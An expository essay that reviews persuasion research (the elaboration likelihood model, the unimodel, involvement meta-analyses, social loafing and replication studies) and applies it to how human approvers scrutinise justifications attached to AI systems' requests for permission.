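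The least knowledgeable students could tell the two kinds of message apart, yet the difference did not affect their opinions, which is more troubling than the main result. On 15-point scales, they rated the strong messages at about 10.5 for validity and the weak ones at about 6.4. Wood and colleagues suspect that these students noticed surface signs of quality, such as statistics and respectable sources, but did not trust their own judgement enough to act on it. In the same way, an approver might accept a justification that they would call thin if asked.

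Wood and colleagues did not assign knowledge at random, and people who know about a subject usually care about it too. In the pretest, knowledge and involvement correlated at 0.51. The researchers checked whether the number of entries a student listed on an unrelated topic, psychological research, predicted the change of opinion about preservation. It did not, so general cleverness or diligence is an unlikely explanation, but greater interest in the environment remains a possible one.

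Experiments on distraction give clearer evidence that ability matters, because researchers can randomly assign people to be distracted. In 1976 Petty, Wells and Brock found that distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less so. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, accept that this result shows distracted people process messages less well. But distraction reduces attention, not knowledge, and removing a distraction doesn't give an approver the knowledge they lack.

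The effect of involvement may also depend on how much people know about the topic. In both experiments of a Purdue University dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, involvement made students more sensitive to argument quality only if they knew little about the topic. Perhaps people who already know a subject weigh the arguments even when they are not involved, or use what they know to defend the opinion they hold. The students who knew little may still have known enough to follow the arguments once they tried, since an exam proposal is not very technical. A database migration is more technical, and an approver who has never run one may be reassured by a four-page justification mainly because of its length.

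### Two kinds of information, or easy and hard information

Kruglanski and Thompson, who call their theory the unimodel, doubt that cues and arguments differ in kind. They compare the two to caplets and tablets of the same painkiller, which may differ in dose but work in the same way. Someone who hears a Dr Smith argue for a ban on freon might reason that freon destroys the ozone layer and that whatever destroys the ozone layer should be banned, or that Dr Smith is an expert and that experts are right. Either way, the listener draws an inference from evidence using an if-then rule they already believe.

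The obvious difficulty for Kruglanski and Thompson's unimodel is that many experiments found that involvement raised the influence of arguments and lowered that of cues. Kruglanski and Thompson reviewed thirteen of the best known and judged that the cue was easier to take in than the arguments in all of them. The cue also came first in most of them. The 1981 exam study, for example, paired a short statement about the source with eight developed arguments. Uninvolved students may have relied on the source because that statement was all they had taken in.

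The 1984 experiment is also on their list. Readers encounter the number and quality of the arguments together, so order can't explain the result there. Difficulty still could, since readers can tell at a glance that there are many arguments but have to think to judge them.

To test this idea, Kruglanski and Thompson made the cue hard to read. In three experiments, students at the University of Maryland read about an educator and then read his letter in favour of compulsory exams. His one-page CV was full of work on either university curricula or physical education for schoolchildren. In the first experiment, the exams were planned either for the students' own university and its neighbours or for universities in the Midwest. In the other two, all the students were involved, but half had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while reading. The third also replaced some of the CVs with a two-sentence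 summary.

The table shows how much further the expert moved opinion than the non-expert, on a scale from −4 to +4.

| | Involved and undistracted | Uninvolved or distracted |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, one-page CV | 1.17 | −0.53 |
| Second experiment, one-page CV | 1.45 | −0.74 |
| Third experiment, one-page CV | 1.86 | −1.08 |
| Third experiment, two-sentence summary | 1.09 | 1.86 |

Expertise described in a one-page CV influenced the students who had the motivation and attention to read it, as arguments usually do. Distraction did not reduce the influence of expertise described in a short summary.

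A fourth experiment used no cues. Its 174 students read two one-sentence arguments for the exams and then six longer ones, and the researchers varied the strength of each set separately. The short arguments acted like a cue, with strong ones beating weak ones by 1.27 points among uninvolved students but by only 0.20 among involved ones. For the long arguments, the difference was 0.08 among uninvolved students and 1.61 among involved ones.

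These results show that difficulty alone can produce the classic pattern, but not that it did so in the earlier experiments. Some of the new results also fit the unimodel poorly. If distracted students failed to absorb the CV, the expert and the non-expert should have been equally persuasive. Instead, the non-expert was more persuasive in all three comparisons, and by more than a point in the third experiment. Kruglanski and Thompson's theory doesn't obviously explain this. In the fourth experiment, the short arguments always came first, so the effect of their brevity can't be separated from the effect of their position.

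### What the older theories can reply

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo allow the same variable to serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how much or in what direction people think. They never defined a cue as something short. Petty and Briñol later extended this to any feature of the source, message, recipient or setting in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*. On this view, involved students who studied the CV may have treated it as an argument. If someone who has spent a career on university curricula favours the exams, that is some evidence that exams work.

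This reply risks making the ELM hard to test, because a theory rules out very little if any piece of information can be given a new role after the results are in. The ELM avoids this problem only if the roles are fixed beforehand, and to some extent they are: information serves as a cue when people are thinking little, as an argument when they are thinking hard, and as a prompt to think further in between. But then the CV should have worked as a cue for the uninvolved students, and it didn't. The ELM therefore needs the added condition that a cue must be easy to process, which is most of what Kruglanski and Thompson wanted to establish.

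Another possible reply is that the CV biased how students read the letter, which mixed strong and weak arguments. Chaiken and Maheswaran had found that kind of bias with ambiguous messages. Kruglanski and Thompson checked by sorting the thoughts that students listed. Thoughts about exams in general, together with new arguments the students had come up with, accounted for the effect of the long CV, but thoughts about the letter's own arguments did not. Kruglanski and Thompson conclude that this was not central or systematic processing, since researchers in both traditions measure such processing by thoughts about the arguments in the message. That conclusion seems too strong, because elaboration includes relating a message to what one already knows, and a student who thinks of a new reason for having exams is surely doing that.

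The heuristic-systematic model can more easily explain why some involved people use cues, because Chaiken and her colleagues were arguing by 1989 that personal relevance can also make people search harder for useful rules of thumb. They still hold that applying a rule such as "experts know best" differs in kind from working through the arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson reply that working through the arguments uses rules too. Their four experiments can't settle this part of the dispute, because both sides expect people to miss whatever they lack the motivation or capacity to take in.

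The theories suggest different ways to fix a bad approval process. If cues and arguments are different in kind, the main task is to get approvers to think. If difficulty is the problem, it might be enough to make the decisive reason short and put it first, since even the uninvolved students in the fourth experiment could tell a good one-sentence argument from a bad one. This could work only for actions whose merits fit into a sentence.

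### A sentence that is both a cue and evidence

Suppose an AI system asks a clerk to approve a change to customer accounts and includes the sentence "The safety team reviewed this." That sentence looks like a standard cue because it is about who examined the change rather than what the change would do.

The team's approval may also be excellent evidence. If ten in every hundred such changes would cause harm, and the team stops eight of those ten and none of the others, then two of the 92 changes it approves are harmful. The chance of harm is about 2 per cent for an approved change, compared with 10 per cent before review. If the team approves everything, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Knowing that the team reviewed a change also doesn't establish that it approved the change, because it may have objected or seen an earlier version.

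One clerk reads the sentence, thinks that safety people know what they are doing, and approves. Another asks what the team checked and how often it turns anything down. In the ELM's terms, the first clerk used the sentence as a cue and the second treated it as an argument. Chaiken would say the first applied a heuristic and the second processed the same fact systematically. For Kruglanski and Thompson, both clerks reasoned from evidence to a conclusion, but the second gathered more evidence.

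Whichever description is right, if the clerks learn that the review was a two-minute automated check instead of a week of tests, the second should become less willing to approve while the first carries on as before. The students who trusted a poll of 1,000 more than a poll of ten passed a similar test. A company could test its own approvers the same way by varying the quality of the review in practice requests.

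## Three kinds of involvement, and which kind an approver has

The exam in the 1981 study would have been equally demanding whether it began the following year or in ten years, but only with the earlier date might the listeners have to take it themselves. Students who expected to escape the exam weighed the arguments less, even though the stakes for those who would sit it were the same. So one of the best-known demonstrations that involvement makes people weigh arguments is also evidence against assuming that high stakes make an approver involved.

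Petty and Cacioppo's theory allows for this gap. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, they assume that people think harder about a message when it is more important to hold a correct attitude. They also suspect that people regard an attitude as correct if it seems good for their own physical or psychological well-being. A stranger's lost savings can affect an approver's well-being only indirectly, through the approver's job, conscience or reputation. These routes roughly match the three kinds of involvement that Johnson and Eagly distinguished in 1989.

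### Outcomes, values and impressions

Johnson and Eagly define involvement as a motivational state that arises when an attitude becomes associated with part of a person's self-concept. Each kind of involvement links the attitude to a different part.

Outcome-relevant involvement comes from a personal goal that someone expects to reach fairly soon, mainly by their own efforts. The exam that Petty and colleagues used is the standard example, because students would have to pass it to get their degrees.

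Value-relevant involvement comes from lasting beliefs about how people should live. Someone who opposes the death penalty because they think all killing is wrong has this kind of involvement. The Sherifs studied this kind. In their theory, it makes a person find more positions unacceptable and feel neutral about few or none, so a message that tries to change their mind is more likely to be unacceptable to them from the start.

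Impression-relevant involvement comes from expecting other people to see and judge one's opinion. In a 1960 experiment, Philip Zimbardo told some participants that their position would reveal a great deal about them, and others that it would reveal nothing. Being held accountable for a decision also creates this involvement. Johnson and Eagly expect people who have it to read attentively so that they can speak knowledgeably. They also expect them to avoid extreme opinions, because moderate ones are easier to defend to an audience whose views they don't know.

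On this classification, Chaiken created impression-relevant involvement in her first experiment, because the involved students expected an interview and a group discussion. Her results and those of the exam study therefore concern different motives, although both papers use the word "involvement".

The boundaries between the three kinds of involvement are partly a matter of definition. Johnson and Eagly concede that keeping one's values and making a good impression are also outcomes people want. They define "outcome" more narrowly because researchers had studied the three kinds in separate traditions.

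Cho and Boster (2005), in *Development and Validation of Value-, Outcome-, and Impression-Relevant Involvement Scales*, asked 283 students at a college in New England to rate statements about abortion, the death penalty, marijuana, jeans and toothpaste. The ratings fell into three groups, as Johnson and Eagly's scheme predicts. Outcome-relevant involvement had the strongest link to seeking information. Impression-relevant involvement was linked to a habit of adapting to what other people expect. Value-relevant involvement was linked to extreme attitudes, but so was outcome-relevant involvement. These are all self-reports, and someone who claims to pay attention to articles about the death penalty may not read them carefully.

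### Thirty-eight studies combined

Johnson and Eagly carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into averages. They gathered 38 studies in which more involved and less involved people had received a message containing arguments. For each study, they calculated Cohen's $d$ for the difference in agreement between the two groups, with a positive value meaning that involvement increased persuasion. They then averaged the studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

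$$\bar{d} = \frac{\sum_i d_i / v_i}{\sum_i 1 / v_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the variance of study $i$'s result, which is smaller when a study has more participants. Two of the studies varied two kinds of involvement, so they appear twice below.

| Kind of involvement | Studies | Average effect (95 per cent interval) | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Strong minus weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-relevant | 15 | −0.48 (−0.57 to −0.40) | −0.28 | −0.58 | 0.30 |
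| Outcome-relevant | 20 | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10) | 0.31 | −0.26 | 0.57 |
| Impression-relevant | 5 | −0.17 (−0.33 to −0.01) | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

The average for outcome-relevant involvement is close to zero (0.02) because involvement made people more receptive to strong arguments and less receptive to weak ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. With value-relevant involvement, people resisted the message whether its arguments were strong or weak.

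The last column shows roughly how much involvement increased sensitivity to argument quality. To see why, let $H$ and $L$ be the average agreement of more and less involved people, with $S$ and $W$ for strong and weak arguments:

$$(H_S - L_S) - (H_W - L_W) = (H_S - H_W) - (L_S - L_W)$$

The left side is the strong-arguments column minus the weak-arguments column, and the right side is the more involved people's sensitivity to argument quality minus that of the less involved people.

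Read this way, value-relevant involvement also made people more sensitive to argument quality, by about half as much as outcome-relevant involvement did. People whose values were at stake moved less towards both strong and weak messages, but the reduction was larger for weak ones. The 0.30 figure is shaky, however, because none of the value-relevant studies reported separate results for strong and weak arguments. Johnson and Eagly instead had 182 students rate the arguments, then classified whole studies as strong or weak, so the figure compares different studies, mostly about different issues. The contrast between strong and weak arguments was also milder than in the outcome-relevant studies, because the weak arguments were rated higher, averaging 7.9 on a 15-point scale against 6.9.

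For outcome-relevant involvement, the results with strong arguments were fairly consistent. Johnson and Eagly had to remove only one of 18 before the rest differed by about as much as chance would produce, and the average rose to 0.41. With weak arguments they had to remove four of 17, which left an average of −0.21. They suggest that someone who studies weak arguments may decide that they settle nothing, and reserve judgement instead of turning against the proposal.

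Stopping bad actions depends on the less consistent effect. An approver who reserves judgement stops the action only if the software waits for a clear yes. If the software proceeds after an hour of silence, or if impatient colleagues are waiting and approving is the easiest response, finding the justification unconvincing may not be enough to stop the action.

### Results that depended on who ran the study

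Johnson and Eagly noticed that the expected pattern in the outcome-relevant results came mainly from studies by Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues. They grouped these studies with a similar one by Leippe and Elkin and labeled the group "Ohio State researchers", because Petty, Cacioppo and Leippe had all earned their doctorates there in the late 1970s.

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Strong minus weak |
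|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State researchers | 0.56 (0.38 to 0.73) | −0.58 (−0.76 to −0.39) | 1.14 |
| Other researchers | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.29) | 0.01 (−0.16 to 0.18) | 0.13 |

The first group found that involvement increased sensitivity to argument quality by 1.14 standard deviations, while the other researchers found an increase of only 0.13. If the results for strong and weak arguments are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the smaller estimate runs from about −0.10 to 0.36. The other researchers' studies are therefore compatible with no increase or a modest one, but not with one close to 1.14.

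Johnson and Eagly divided the studies this way after seeing the results. That tends to exaggerate differences, because trying enough groupings will usually turn up one that looks important. But this gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason, and it hardly changed when they moved Leippe and Elkin's study to the other group or left it out.

They considered several explanations:

- **Clearer arguments.** The Ohio State researchers might have used stronger strong arguments and weaker weak ones. The student ratings showed no such difference, although the original participants may have seen the arguments differently.
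- **Less familiar issues.** Participants knew little about the issue in 15 of the 20 studies. Of the other five, two came from the Ohio State group and three from elsewhere, so familiarity explains little.
- **More effective ways of creating involvement.** The procedures looked very similar, but 40 per cent of the studies had no suitable check on whether participants felt involved, so Johnson and Eagly could not test this.
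- **Selective publication.** The theory's authors may have held back weak results that less committed researchers were willing to report. Johnson and Eagly could not test this either.

The two untested explanations have different implications for approvals. If the other researchers failed to make their students care, an approver with a real personal interest might show the large effect. If the Ohio State group left its weaker results unpublished, the small effect is more accurate, and personal involvement does little to make people examine reasons. The 1989 data don't show which explanation is right, though later replications can help.

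Johnson and Eagly add that they were not testing the ELM, since Petty and Cacioppo care more about the effect of argument quality at each level of involvement than about the effect of involvement at each level of quality. But the equation above shows that the interaction is the same number whichever effect is compared, so the split is still a problem for the theory.

The outcome-relevant studies also covered a narrow range of topics. Sixteen of the 20 used university issues, and 11 of those used comprehensive exams. Three used advertisements, and only one used a social policy question. Researchers nearly always created involvement by presenting a change as closer in time or place. The studies therefore showed mostly that students pay more attention to the arguments for an exam if they might have to take it.

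*Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* provides some support from a different kind of experiment, which varied which of two people in a discussion was more prominent. People tend to give too much weight to whatever catches the eye, including the more visible speaker. Students whom the issue would affect personally gave ratings that reflected the arguments, whoever was easier to see. The less involved students' ratings looked more like snap judgements. A second experiment, which compared students who already differed in involvement, supported the same conclusion. This makes it less likely that the effect is limited to messages about exams, but the involved people were again students with something of their own at stake.

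### One process or several

In a 1990 critique, *Involvement and persuasion: Tradition versus integration*, Petty and Cacioppo argued that value-relevant and outcome-relevant involvement do not need separate explanations. On their view, personal importance of either kind makes people think more about a message. If those people also have firm opinions and plenty of knowledge to defend them, the extra thinking will favour what they already believe. Resistance would then come from prior opinions and knowledge, not from a special effect of values.

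The design of the older studies supports this objection. In ten of the 15 value-relevant studies, researchers sorted people by their answers instead of assigning them to conditions at random, and in three more they used different issues for high and low involvement. Johnson and Eagly also judged that participants had considerable knowledge of the issue in nine of the value-relevant studies and in none of the outcome-relevant ones.

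Johnson and Eagly anticipated the objection in a footnote to their 1989 review, acknowledging that someone using the ELM could reduce the two kinds of involvement to one by attributing the resistance to biased thinking. They considered this premature because it relied on untested assumptions about how people think. They also pointed out that researchers had measured value-relevant involvement in many ways, so a critic would need a different alternative explanation for each. They defended the distinction again in their 1990 reply to Petty and Cacioppo.

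The point about many methods is weaker than it sounds, because a single alternative explanation could cover most of them. Someone who rates abortion as important, belongs to a campaign group or rejects most positions on the issue probably also knows a lot about it and made up their mind long ago. Johnson and Eagly accept that they cannot separate values from knowledge in their data, and add that the two usually go together outside the laboratory too.

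Later evidence favours Petty and Cacioppo on how people read. Experimenters in the late 1960s had found that attitudes resist later attack if people first consider a message in light of important values. *Opening the mind before it closes*, a Purdue University dissertation, reports that considering important values also makes people process the message more, even when they do not see the resulting attitude as expressing their core values. It therefore seems that considering values can lead people to read carefully at first and resist persuasion afterwards. Many of the older studies may have tested people at the later stage.

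Other researchers still used a three-way division. Wood (2000), in *Attitude change*, reports that theories of why people agree with others had long contrasted two motives, wanting accurate information and wanting to meet expectations, but were converging on three. This does not settle the 1990 dispute, because all three motives could trigger the same process. The kinds of involvement seem to be real as motives, but it remains doubtful that people process arguments differently under each one.

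The two views make different predictions about an approver with strong values and no settled opinion. Suppose an AI system asks a hospital administrator who cares deeply about privacy to approve sharing patient records with a new research project, and this is the first request of its kind. If Petty and Cacioppo are right, the administrator's values should make them read the request more closely and respond to a good case. Johnson and Eagly would expect a more defensive reading. By the fiftieth such request, the administrator will have a settled opinion, and both sides would expect it to bias the reading.

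### How much the approver already knows

Johnson and Eagly suspected that outcome-relevant involvement has its usual effect only while people are forming an opinion. Most students have never thought about comprehensive exams and may have no real attitude until a researcher asks for one.

In Johnson's dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, involvement increased sensitivity to argument quality only among people who knew little about the topic. Participants in the first experiment reported how much they knew. In the second, Johnson varied knowledge experimentally and got the same result, which makes it hard to attribute the first finding to some other difference between well-informed and poorly informed students. He concluded that outcome-relevant involvement may not affect firmly established attitudes.

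The study that Johnson and Eagly removed from the strong-arguments group, Akiva Liberman's 1988 master's thesis, supports the same conclusion. Its message argued for essay exams over multiple-choice ones, a subject students have plenty of experience with. Involvement made the students less receptive to the strong arguments. Johnson and Eagly suggest that the students' own experience of exams may have outweighed arguments they recognised as strong.

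This seems to conflict with Wood and colleagues' finding that the most knowledgeable students were the ones whose opinions followed argument quality. But they measured how knowledge relates to sensitivity to argument quality, while Johnson measured how much involvement adds to that sensitivity. Involvement may add little for knowledgeable people because they already weigh arguments well. Wood and colleagues' results fit that explanation better than Johnson's view that such people have already made up their minds, although the knowledgeable students probably also cared more about the environment.

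One explanation describes an expert who examines every proposed database change properly, and the other describes an expert who applies an existing view of database changes to each request. Neither expert becomes much more careful when the stakes rise.

### An owner, an employee and a reviewer of strangers' cases

A photographer has outcome-relevant involvement when her AI agent asks to delete what it describes as duplicates from her only archive, because she would soon lose her own work if the agent were wrong. Her position resembles that of the involved students in the exam studies.

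The link from personal stakes to involvement also has the best evidence. Twelve of the 20 outcome-relevant studies checked whether the participants who were meant to feel more involved actually did. Ten found a clear difference, and the other two had mixed or marginal results. This success rate is inflated because Johnson and Eagly left out studies in which the check had plainly failed. Nearly all the experiments compared an issue that affects people with one that does not, so they do not show that the photographer would read more carefully before risking ten thousand pictures than before risking ten.

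Her personal interest may also give her an opinion before she reads anything. Johnson and Eagly raise this possibility about the exam studies, since students who learn that an exam is coming to their own university may oppose it immediately. Petty and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it, but only 18 students rated the exam without hearing a message, too few to rule it out. A photographer who badly needs disk space might favour the deletion just as quickly.

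When an employee who approves payments for an insurance company lets a fraudulent claim through, however, the company loses the money. The employee may want to keep the job, which is a reason to read carefully, but may also want to get a bonus and go home on time, which may be reasons to clear the queue. A large loss to the company would plausibly produce outcome-relevant involvement in the employee, but this is an inference. It depends on whether the company links its losses to the employee, for instance by tracing bad payments back to the people who approved them.

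If a manager looks at the approvals, the employee also has impression-relevant involvement. In the five studies of this kind, involvement made people slightly harder to persuade, equally so whether the arguments were strong or weak. An employee who behaved like those participants would refuse a few more requests without getting better at choosing which ones. Five studies are not many, and only two of them varied both outcome-relevant and impression-relevant involvement in the same experiment. Leippe and Elkin found clearly different effects for the two kinds, while Neises, in a 1988 dissertation, found less difference.

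Johnson and Eagly also describe related experiments in which people who learned what their audience thought tended to move towards that view before any discussion. An employee who knows that the manager wants claims paid quickly may likewise lean towards approval, and one who knows that the manager worries about fraud may lean against it. When experimenters cancelled the expected discussion, participants' opinions went most of the way back to where they started. Caution that comes from expecting an audit may similarly fade once audits stop.

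Suppose a contractor reviews an AI system's changes to welfare payments for thousands of people they will never meet. The stakes are higher than in either of the other cases, because a mistake could leave families unable to pay their rent. Yet the contractor may have no outcome-relevant involvement in Johnson and Eagly's sense, because other people's rent is not one of the contractor's own near-term goals. Researchers in the outcome-relevant studies created involvement by linking the issue to participants' own goals, never through harm to strangers alone, so we can only infer that high stakes for strangers would make the contractor involved.

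The inference could still be right. Petty and Cacioppo list personal responsibility among the things that motivate people to think, and many people care about strangers. If that caring is value-relevant involvement, the 1989 averages suggest that a contractor who believes nobody should be left without an income might resist a proposal to stop payments, strongly if the case was weak and less strongly if it was good. That would protect claimants, but the contractor would also reject some justified changes.

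The contractor's response to a proposal that suits their values, such as restoring payments to people whose claims look fraudulent, is harder to predict. Johnson and Eagly left out messages that people already agreed with, so their averages don't cover this case. If involved people defend their existing opinions, as Johnson and Eagly believe, this contractor might examine a welcome proposal less critically than an indifferent reviewer would.

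### One of five signatories

When the stakes are high, organisations often require more signatures. More people then look at a request, but each of them may read it less carefully.

Petty, Harkins and Williams tested this in 1980. They had students evaluate a message, and led some to believe that they alone were responsible for evaluating it and others that they shared the responsibility with a group. The students who shared responsibility put in less thought, and the quality of the arguments had less effect on their opinions. The subject of the message and its consequences were the same for everyone, so sharing responsibility weakened scrutiny without changing the stakes, just as moving the exam ten years away did.

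Two experiments in *Cognitive effort in additive task groups* (1985) gave similar results for judgements that combine several pieces of information. In the second, which had 41 participants, people who judged alone used more of the available information than those who were among several evaluators. Their judgements were also better predicted by a weighted sum of the information, which suggests that they applied their standards more consistently.

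Psychologists call this reduction in effort social loafing. The classic example is rope pulling, in which a group pulls with less force than its members' individual pulls added together. Social loafing also occurs in mental work. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* reports that people in the largest teams put in about 30 per cent less effort than people working independently.

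The review *Making better decisions in groups* lists three beliefs that encourage loafing: that nobody can identify one's contribution, that the group could do without it, and that other members will not pull their weight. Recording who approved a request addresses the first belief, and *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* notes that loafing can decrease when people believe someone is measuring their individual performance. But a signature doesn't show how carefully the approver read the request. The fifth person to sign can also see four earlier signatures and may reasonably think the group could do without theirs.

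Five careless readers may still be better than one careful one. Suppose a person who signs alone catches half of all bad requests, and any signatory can block one. Five people who each caught half, independently of one another, would together catch

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

or 97 per cent. If sharing the job lowered each person's rate by 30 per cent, from 50 to 35 per cent, they would still catch

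$$1 - 0.65^5 \approx 0.88$$

Each person's rate would have to fall below about 13 per cent before five signatories did worse than one.

This calculation assumes that the five people make independent errors, which is doubtful. They all read the same justification from the same AI system, so an omission that misleads one of them will probably mislead the others. In the extreme case they all catch or miss the same requests, and the group catches only 35 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for one person with sole responsibility. An organisation could reduce both problems by giving each signatory a different question to answer, such as whether a backup exists or whether the affected customers have agreed. Each person's work would then be harder to do without, and a single misleading sentence would be less likely to fool all five.

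## How well the findings have held up

The people who developed the theory ran both the 1981 exam study, which had 145 participants, and the razor study, which had 160. Johnson and Eagly's review suggested that other researchers got much smaller effects. The claim that involvement makes people weigh arguments therefore needs support from larger studies by researchers with less stake in the answer. Some such support exists, but most of it concerns related claims rather than involvement itself.

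### Taking in the source and the arguments together

Stiff (1985), in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, a dissertation that became a journal article the following year, interpreted the ELM as requiring people to choose between arguments and cues. He asked why a highly involved person couldn't work harder and take in both the arguments and the source, and why someone who wanted to save effort would process anything at all.

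Stiff preferred the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 1973 model of attention, in which people have a limited but elastic capacity that they can divide among several things at once. Stiff predicted that arguments would matter more as involvement rose. The source would matter most to moderately involved people, because highly involved people would concentrate on the arguments and have little attention left for anything else.

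To test this, he combined 31 estimates of how much supporting information changed people's attitudes and 10 estimates of how much the source's credibility did. The table gives the average correlations after he corrected for measurement error.

| Involvement | Supporting information | Source credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Moderate | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Both columns fit his predictions. A correlation of 0.12 corresponds to a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.24, and one of 0.32 to about 0.68, so supporting information had nearly three times the effect on highly involved people. If the middle row is right, giving an indifferent approver a small stake in the outcome could make them rely more on the AI system's reputation.

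But the evidence for that row is thin. Only a few of the studies varied involvement. For most of the others, five doctoral students judged from the topic and year of publication how involved the participants would have been. Stiff also left out one study in which a credible source made people agree less, and he had only four estimates of the source's effect under moderate involvement.

Petty, Cacioppo and two colleagues replied in 1987 that the ELM had never ruled out processing several kinds of information at once. They objected that Stiff's analysis of sources had too small a sample, lacked statistical significance and might have put studies in the wrong categories. They also pointed out that some of his message variables, such as the number of arguments, can persuade people by either route.

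These objections seriously weaken the results in the source column, but they weaken those in the other column less. If people had used the number of arguments only as a cue, involvement should have reduced its effect, and including studies that varied it would have hidden part of the increase from 0.12 to 0.32. But extra arguments also persuade involved people when the arguments are strong, so this column doesn't isolate sensitivity to argument quality. It also isn't independent evidence, because Stiff included experiments by Chaiken and by Petty's group.

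Stiff recommended testing three levels of involvement, because an experiment with only two cannot show a rise followed by a fall. The exam and razor studies also have this limitation, and many approvers probably fall between the two levels they compared.

### A larger meta-analysis

In 2015 Carpenter combined 134 effects from experiments that compared strong and weak arguments under both central and peripheral processing. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a page on a teaching website, reports that strong arguments had a larger advantage under central processing, as the ELM predicts, and calls this the strongest confirmation the model has received.

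The number of effects makes it unlikely that the pattern is a fluke of a few laboratories. That number is weaker evidence of how large the pattern is, because selective publication would inflate the average however many studies it included. "Central processing" is also broader than involvement, since it covers people who were thinking hard for any reason.

Carpenter also found that the pattern was weaker in experiments that measured opinions both before and after the message, possibly because people who have just stated an opinion want to stay consistent with it. The same may be true of an approver who has already told a colleague that a request looks fine.

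He also found that ratings of how strongly the experiments manipulated their variables did not reliably predict the size of the effect. This is evidence against the idea that researchers outside the Ohio State group got smaller effects because they created involvement less effectively, but it is weak because such ratings are a rough measure of what participants felt.

Another problem, according to Simply Psychology's page, is that researchers seldom measure elaboration directly. They usually infer it from the effect it is supposed to explain, the greater influence of argument quality. When an experiment fails to find that effect, a defender of the theory can say that the participants were not elaborating enough. The best protection is to agree on a procedure before seeing the results, which is roughly what researchers did when testing a related finding about need for cognition.

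### Do people who enjoy thinking respond more to good arguments?

In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Morris recruited students who scored in the top or bottom third on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking. The students read strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams at their university, then rated the arguments and reported how persuaded they were. Strong arguments did better in both groups, but their advantage was much larger among the students high in need for cognition (partial eta squared of 0.17 for the interaction).

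Three decades later, *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the study at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada. The large team mainly wanted to know whether experiments give different results early and late in the academic term. They ran this experiment and nine others in a session of about half an hour, and had consulted the original researchers about procedures where they could.

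Among the 2,365 students analyzed, strong arguments still got higher ratings than weak ones, but need for cognition did not detectably affect the gap ($F$ = 0.129, $p$ = 0.72). Ebersole and colleagues found a similar result when they kept only the top and bottom thirds of students by need for cognition, as the original study had.

The effect of argument quality itself was also smaller in *Many Labs 3*. Partial eta squared fell from 0.59 in 1983 to 0.033, so the gap between strong and weak arguments fell from about 2.4 standard deviations to about 0.4. A random reader of the strong arguments would have given a higher rating than a random reader of the weak ones about 95 per cent of the time in 1983, but only about 60 per cent of the time in *Many Labs 3*, where chance would be 50 per cent. This is at least as discouraging as the missing interaction for anyone hoping that approvers will notice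 bad justifications. The *Many Labs 3* students were doing ten tasks in half an hour, which also makes them more like an approver with a queue than students doing a single task.

A smaller gap leaves less room for an interaction, so the two results may be connected. The $F$ values allow a rough check. In 1983 the gap was about 3.3 standard deviations in the top third and 1.5 in the bottom third, a ratio of 2.2. If that ratio had held in *Many Labs 3*, the gaps would have been about 0.5 and 0.2, a difference of nearly 0.3. The data for the whole sample suggest a difference of no more than about 0.2, so even a scaled-down version of the original pattern fits poorly, though the mismatch is small.

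Ebersole and colleagues also considered whether the short questionnaire they had used to save time could explain their result. Its reliability, a measure of how consistently the questions measure the same thing, was 0.67, against 0.87 for the original 34 questions. By the standard formula, the lower reliability would shrink the interaction by about an eighth, which is too little to make an effect as large as the original disappear.

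*Many Labs 3* prints the title of Petty and Cacioppo's 1979 involvement paper above its account of the 1983 study, so a reader could easily mistake the result for a failed test of involvement. The project nearly ran such a test by accident when a technical fault at one site gave about 200 students a proposal for exams at a different institution, which is how Petty and Cacioppo had created low involvement in 1979. Ebersole and colleagues dropped these students from the analysis.

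### The revised protocol

Petty and Cacioppo responded in 2016 that limitations of the *Many Labs 3* procedure could explain the failure to replicate. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then tested some of those limitations in an experiment. Their revised protocol produced the interaction, but the *Many Labs 3* protocol did not.

That looked like a vindication, so the replicators tested it as well. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated the new experiment at nine sites with 1,219 participants. Under the revised protocol, people higher in need for cognition again responded more to argument quality ($p$ < 0.001). The effect size was an $f^2$ of 0.025, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.006 to 0.056. This measure is partial eta squared in another form:

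$$f^2 = \frac{\eta_p^2}{1 - \eta_p^2}$$

An $f^2$ of 0.025 corresponds to a partial eta squared of about 0.024, a seventh of the 1983 figure. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the 1983 study left out the middle third of scores, which makes a trait's effect look larger. If need for cognition follows a bell curve, the new result means that the gap between strong and weak arguments was about 0.7 standard deviations larger in the top third than in the bottom third. The corresponding figure for 1983 is about 1.8.

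Ebersole and colleagues did not replicate the revised protocol's advantage. The interaction it produced was not significantly larger than the old protocol's ($p$ = 0.135). The two protocols may still differ, since a difference between two interactions is even harder to detect than one interaction, but the failure in *Many Labs 3* is left without a confirmed explanation. Both effect sizes that Luttrell and colleagues had reported also fell outside the new study's 95 per cent intervals.

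Ebersole and colleagues still recommended using the revised protocol with large samples in future work. That seems reasonable, since the interaction probably exists but is much smaller than the first study suggested and may be hard to produce outside carefully designed conditions.

FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only *Many Labs 3* and records the outcome as "mixed". That is accurate for the study as a whole, because strong arguments did get higher ratings, but the study did not find the interaction between need for cognition and argument quality.

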